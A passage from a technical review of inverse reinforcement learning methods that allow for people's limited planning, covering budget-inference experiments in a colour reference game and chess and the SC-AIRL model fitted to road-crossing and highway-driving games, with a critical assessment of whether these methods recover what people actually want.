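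The method recovered the depths almost perfectly, whereas the temperatures in the Boltzmann model did not differ significantly between the agents. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. They did not measure this, and some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random. If their suggestion is right, an analyst can learn how far someone plans and still be wrong about what that person wants.

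The rule of thumb may be one reason. It averages the exits' rewards, weighting exit $i$ by $e^{-d_iR_i}$, where $d_i$ is its distance and $R_i$ its reward. Suppose exits A and B are both three steps from a square, and A is worth 1. The square's estimated value is 1.00 if B is also worth 1, 1.05 if B is worth 2, and 1.00 if B is worth 3. An agent whose search reaches B values it at nearly its full reward, but an agent whose search stops three steps short behaves almost identically in all three cases. An analyst can learn hardly anything about B's reward from that agent's moves from there, even if they know the search depth exactly.

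The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which two people see the same three colours. The speaker describes one colour, and the listener tries to pick it. Here the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. Suppose the target is a bluish purple and one of the other colours is a more typical purple. A listener who takes words literally picks the target 50% of the time on hearing "purple" and 80% of the time on hearing "blue". A speaker who reasons about this listener chooses each word with probability proportional to its chance of success, so between these two words they say "blue" with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.5)\approx0.62$.

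The models had to identify the target from what the speaker said:

| Model of the speaker | Players grouped by skill | Rounds grouped by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred budgets | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| Inferred temperatures | 83.9% | 83.5% |

A model that took every description literally was right 83.3% of the time. Inferring budgets raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one grouping, or about five of the roughly 4,700 test rounds, and lowered it with the other.

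The inferred budgets were easier to interpret than the temperatures. The weakest pairs of players seemed to use only literal descriptions, while stronger pairs used a mixture, and reasoning about the listener appeared only in the hardest rounds. This is interesting as a description of how people communicate, but modelling the players' limits barely improved the inferences about their private goals. The colour game is the only one of the three tests in which people had private goals that the researchers knew.

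For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising lines of play. The budget is the number of positions added to the search. They trained a network on about 6 million moves by human players to estimate the value of a position and suggest likely moves. They then held this network fixed and fitted distributions of budgets to a set of about 75,000 moves.

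With players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.17% of moves. The comparison model, which predicted 43.77%, was a search whose balance between exploring new moves and following good ones varied between groups, rather than a Boltzmann model. Most of the model's improvement over the network alone came from adding search. The network alone predicted 42.06% of moves, and a search with the same budget of 100 for every player predicted 43.64%.

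The inferred budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as we would expect if the budgets measure how much people think. But the model used one value network for all players, so it could represent a strong player who judged positions better at first glance only as someone who searched more. Researchers who studied a simpler board game had found that experts also overlook fewer patterns. This objection applies less to the link with time, although players who prefer fast games may differ from those who prefer slow ones.

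In the chess test, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so they did not infer anyone's preferences. This assumption is reasonable in chess and let them study limits separately from preferences. It also means that the budgets' success in chess is no evidence of how well the method infers rewards from people's behaviour.

### One reward and several depths

The budgets in these tests varied at random, with a distribution that did not depend on the position. In laboratory studies, people planned less far ahead under time pressure and seemed to adjust their planning depth to the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore built State-Conditional Adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL), a model in which planning depth depends on the state. They fitted it separately to each participant in two computer games.

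The method builds on adversarial IRL, which alternates between training a classifier and training a policy. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the participant and not from the policy $\pi$:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward the method is learning. Training the classifier raises the reward for actions that the participant takes more often than the policy, and lowers it for actions that the policy takes more often. The policy then learns to earn more of the revised reward. These two steps repeat in the hope that the classifier will no longer be able to tell the policy's actions from the participant's.

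SC-AIRL uses four policies with different depths, all learning from the same reward. To train the policy of depth $h$, the program acts in the game and calculates how much better each action turned out than expected:

$$A_t^{(h)}=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V^h(s_{t+1})-V^h(s_t).$$

The critic $V^h(s)$ is a learned estimate of all the reward that will follow from state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $\lambda=0.95$ further reduces the influence of later steps. The calculation of $A_t^{(h)}$ stops early if the game ends within $h$ steps. Training makes actions with a positive $A_t^{(h)}$ more probable.

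No discount factor can reproduce this cut-off. With $h=5$, the first five rewards have weights of 1, 0.94, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.78, and all later rewards have a weight of zero. A discount factor that matched the first five weights would give the sixth reward a weight of 0.74.

The cut-off applies only to rewards that enter the sum directly. Later rewards still count through the critic, so a policy with a depth of 2 can respond to a reward twenty steps away if its critic has learned to predict it. With a perfect critic, every $\delta$ after the first would be zero on average and all depths would learn the same behaviour. In practice the critics are imperfect, and the depth determines how much a policy relies on observed rewards instead of the critic's estimate.

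Depth in SC-AIRL therefore describes how a policy was trained, not how many steps ahead it computes before each action. During play, every policy just takes the current state and returns a probability for each action. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a "model-derived proxy" for foresight, which seems right.

### How the router chooses a depth

Once the four policies have finished training, a separate network called the router assigns a weight $p(h\mid s)$ to each depth in each state. The model's probability for an action is the weighted average

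$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=\sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi^h(a\mid s).$$

The router learns the weights that make the participant's actions most probable. Suppose that beside a passing car a shallow policy waits 40% of the time and a deep policy waits 20% of the time. If the participant waits 35% of the time, the best weights are 0.75 for the shallow policy and 0.25 for the deep one. The participant may be planning less far ahead, but the router would learn the same weights for someone who plans as far ahead as usual but is especially hesitant near cars. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a change in how randomly people choose near vehicles could look like a change in depth.

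The method first learns the reward, giving all four depths equal weight in every state, and then holds the reward fixed while it fits the router. What the router learns about a person's foresight therefore never corrects the estimate of what that person wants. Kim and colleagues also tried training the router and reward together, which reduced the share of actions that the model predicted correctly from 76.8% to 72.6% in one version, scored on the training data. Separate training is sensible for prediction, but it gives up much of the benefit of inferring a limit and a reward jointly.

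### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

In the first game, 52 people each had 30 seconds to guide a figure across several roads. They earned points for progress and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the car's colour. The available planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. A step lasted 0.1 seconds when the player waited and 0.4 seconds when they moved, so a depth of 10 could cover anywhere from one to four seconds.

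The second game used records that Lee and colleagues had published in 2024. In it, 47 people drove along a three-lane road with 35 other cars, and their score grew with the square of their speed. The depths were 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps of 0.2 seconds each. For both games, the researchers kept some of the maps or traffic scenarios out of training and measured how often each model's most probable action was the one that the person took:

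| Model | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth for everyone (5 or 12 steps) | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL predicted actions better than the other methods that learn a reward. The differences between policies of different depths also make some sense. On the highway, policies of depth 24 braked more and accelerated less than those of depth 12, and they crashed in about 78% of episodes, compared with 87% for depth 12. In the crossing game, the deeper policies waited less and moved backwards or sideways more when they were near cars.

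Varying the depth by state accounts for only part of the improvement. In one highway training run, the standard method was right 62.4% of the time and a single depth 65.1%. Averaging the four depths with equal weights raised this to 68.8%, and the best weights fixed across states gave 69.4%. The full router reached 72.0%. Averaging several imperfect models often improves predictions, even when they differ in something other than planning depth. Kim and colleagues did not include a mixture of policies with full look-ahead, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on limited depth.

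A stricter measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actions people took, where lower is better. SC-AIRL scored 1.58 in the crossing game and 1.51 on the highway. This was only slightly better than the 1.61 that would result from giving each of the five actions a probability of 20%, because SC-AIRL sometimes gave very low probabilities to actions that people took. The standard method did this far more often and scored 15.7 and 4.4.

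Plain imitation, which predicts actions from the state without any reward or theory of planning, scored 0.95 and 0.62. Its accuracy on the highway was 79.4%, but drivers left the controls alone 79.4% of the time in the test episodes, so a rule that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched that accuracy and beaten SC-AIRL.

SC-AIRL has a clearer advantage when the models play the game themselves. People crossed successfully in 52% of the test episodes. SC-AIRL's agents came closest to this rate, succeeding in 60%, while agents trained with the standard method succeeded in 79%. Agents trained by plain imitation succeeded in only 38%, perhaps because small errors led them into situations that people had rarely faced. A model of rewards and limits may therefore be useful for simulating how people cross roads, even though imitation predicts single actions better.

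### Anxiety, impulsivity and repeated training

If the inferred depths describe something real about people, they should be related to evidence from outside the game. Kim and colleagues used questionnaires to test two such relationships.

In the crossing game, people with higher anxiety scores had inferred depths that varied less between situations. The correlation was $-0.30$ ($p=0.033$), but it weakened to $-0.23$ ($p=0.108$) when the researchers controlled for people's scores in the game. The researchers also simulated agents that kept each participant's overall mixture of depths but used it in every state. When they refitted the router to this simulated behaviour, the measured variability still correlated with anxiety ($-0.24$). The original result could therefore reflect differences in people's overall mixture of depths rather than in how they adapted to situations.

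The other test concerned motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking. Kim and colleagues measured how much each person's inferred depth changed near another vehicle. After controlling for game score, they found that this change correlated with impulsivity at $+0.42$ on the highway ($p=0.003$) and $-0.25$ in the crossing game ($p=0.080$). They point out that most people's inferred depth increased near cars on the highway and decreased near cars in the crossing game, so the opposite signs would both mean that more impulsive people shifted further in the usual direction. The crossing result is too uncertain to add much support for this explanation.

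These measures also depended on how long the router trained. In the crossing game, when training ended as soon as predictions on separate data stopped improving, the measures had almost no correlation with anxiety ($-0.08$). After 10,000 training steps the correlation was $-0.34$, but the average negative log probability on the test maps had risen from 1.50 to 2.20. Kim and colleagues used 500 steps. Of the training lengths that still beat equal weights on held-out data, this one gave the most consistent depth measures across training runs. That is a reasonable rule for studying individual differences, but the relationship with anxiety appeared only in routers that predicted new behaviour less well.

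On the highway, the shift in depth near a vehicle was hard to reproduce. When the researchers retrained the whole model from a different random start, people's new values had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their old ones. The researchers averaged three runs to reduce this problem. A single run would be a poor basis for saying that one driver looks further ahead than another.

This instability seems to arise because training new policies changes what "deep" and "shallow" mean for each person. The router was not the main source, since in simulations that held the four policies fixed, refitting it recovered the ranking of people's depth shifts with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.84. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the full method, including the reward and policies, could recover known depths from independently simulated people.

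### How much the reward changed

The predictions changed considerably when Kim and colleagues allowed for limited foresight, but the inferred rewards did not. They compared the rewards that SC-AIRL and the standard method gave to the same actions in the same states, for each participant:

| Correlation between learned rewards | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL and the standard method | 0.75 | 0.86 |
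| Repeated runs of SC-AIRL | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Repeated runs of the standard method | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Changing the planner altered the inferred reward little more than rerunning the same method with a different random seed. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence of consistency. The result is reassuring because it shows that the reward does not depend entirely on the choice of planner, but it also means that modelling people's limits hardly changed what they were inferred to want. In the two-café example, by contrast, allowing for a short look-ahead reversed the inferred preference.

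Agreement between the methods is weak evidence that either is right, because both learned from the same behaviour in the same game. Two different participants' rewards might also be similar, since everyone was playing for the same score. Even highly correlated reward functions can lead to different advice, because their values may be similar in thousands of ordinary moments but differ in the few when someone has to decide whether to step in front of a car.

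The way the classifier learns provides another reason for caution. Suppose training succeeded completely, so that the mixed policy matched the participant and the classifier gave every action a probability of one half. Its formula would then require $e^{r(s,a)}=\pi(a\mid s)$, or

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

This is the reward that explains any behaviour with a one-step Boltzmann planner, by rewarding people for whatever they are likely to do. It would be the same whichever depths the analyst used. SC-AIRL assumes that its reward contains no potential shaping, but this assumption does not prevent the classifier from learning this reward. Standard adversarial IRL includes a separate shaping term that can absorb some of the difference, but what remains may not be the person's true reward.

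The fitted rewards did not reach this extreme. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest car was. In all ten, the learned reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. It is sensible to separate wants from actions in this way, since someone waiting for a gap in the traffic presumably wants to cross. But the standard method's reward showed the same pattern, so the separation did not depend on inferring a limited depth.

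Kim and colleagues also gave every adversarial IRL model they tested a fixed reward or penalty at the end of an episode, such as $-50$ for a collision on the highway, in addition to the reward it was learning. The policies were therefore penalized for crashing even if the learned reward did not discourage it. This probably made training easier, but it means that the learned reward only partly describes what drives the policies, and it builds in an assumption about how much participants minded crashing.

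### Predictions are not a test of preferences

Kim and colleagues describe the learned reward as a summary of one person's behaviour in one environment, and do not claim that it is the person's true reward. They also do not use it to predict what the person would do if the environment worked differently. This is careful, but the main reason for inferring preferences was to predict behaviour under new conditions.

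The game's score cannot show whether the inferred reward is correct. The designers of the crossing game know exactly how many points each outcome is worth, but the score affected at most about \$3.60 of a participant's pay. Someone who found waiting boring might have accepted more collisions than the points justified. A difference between the inferred reward and the score could therefore be an error or an accurate reflection of that boredom.

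Better predictions do not show that the inferred preferences are correct either. Plain imitation predicted individual actions best in both games, without inferring what anyone wants. Tian and colleagues' results are somewhat more informative, because different assumptions about reasoning led to different rewards, and the model with inferred levels reproduced who gave way in considerably more cases than the other two models did. But the rewards and the model of reasoning were tested together, so an error in one could have made up for an error in the other.

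An experiment could separate people's limits from their preferences by changing only the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure to test whether the inferred planning depth falls. The experiment would also test the inferred reward. Time pressure should not change how much someone minds being hit by a car, so if the inferred reward changed along with the depth, the method would be counting an effect of the limit as a preference.
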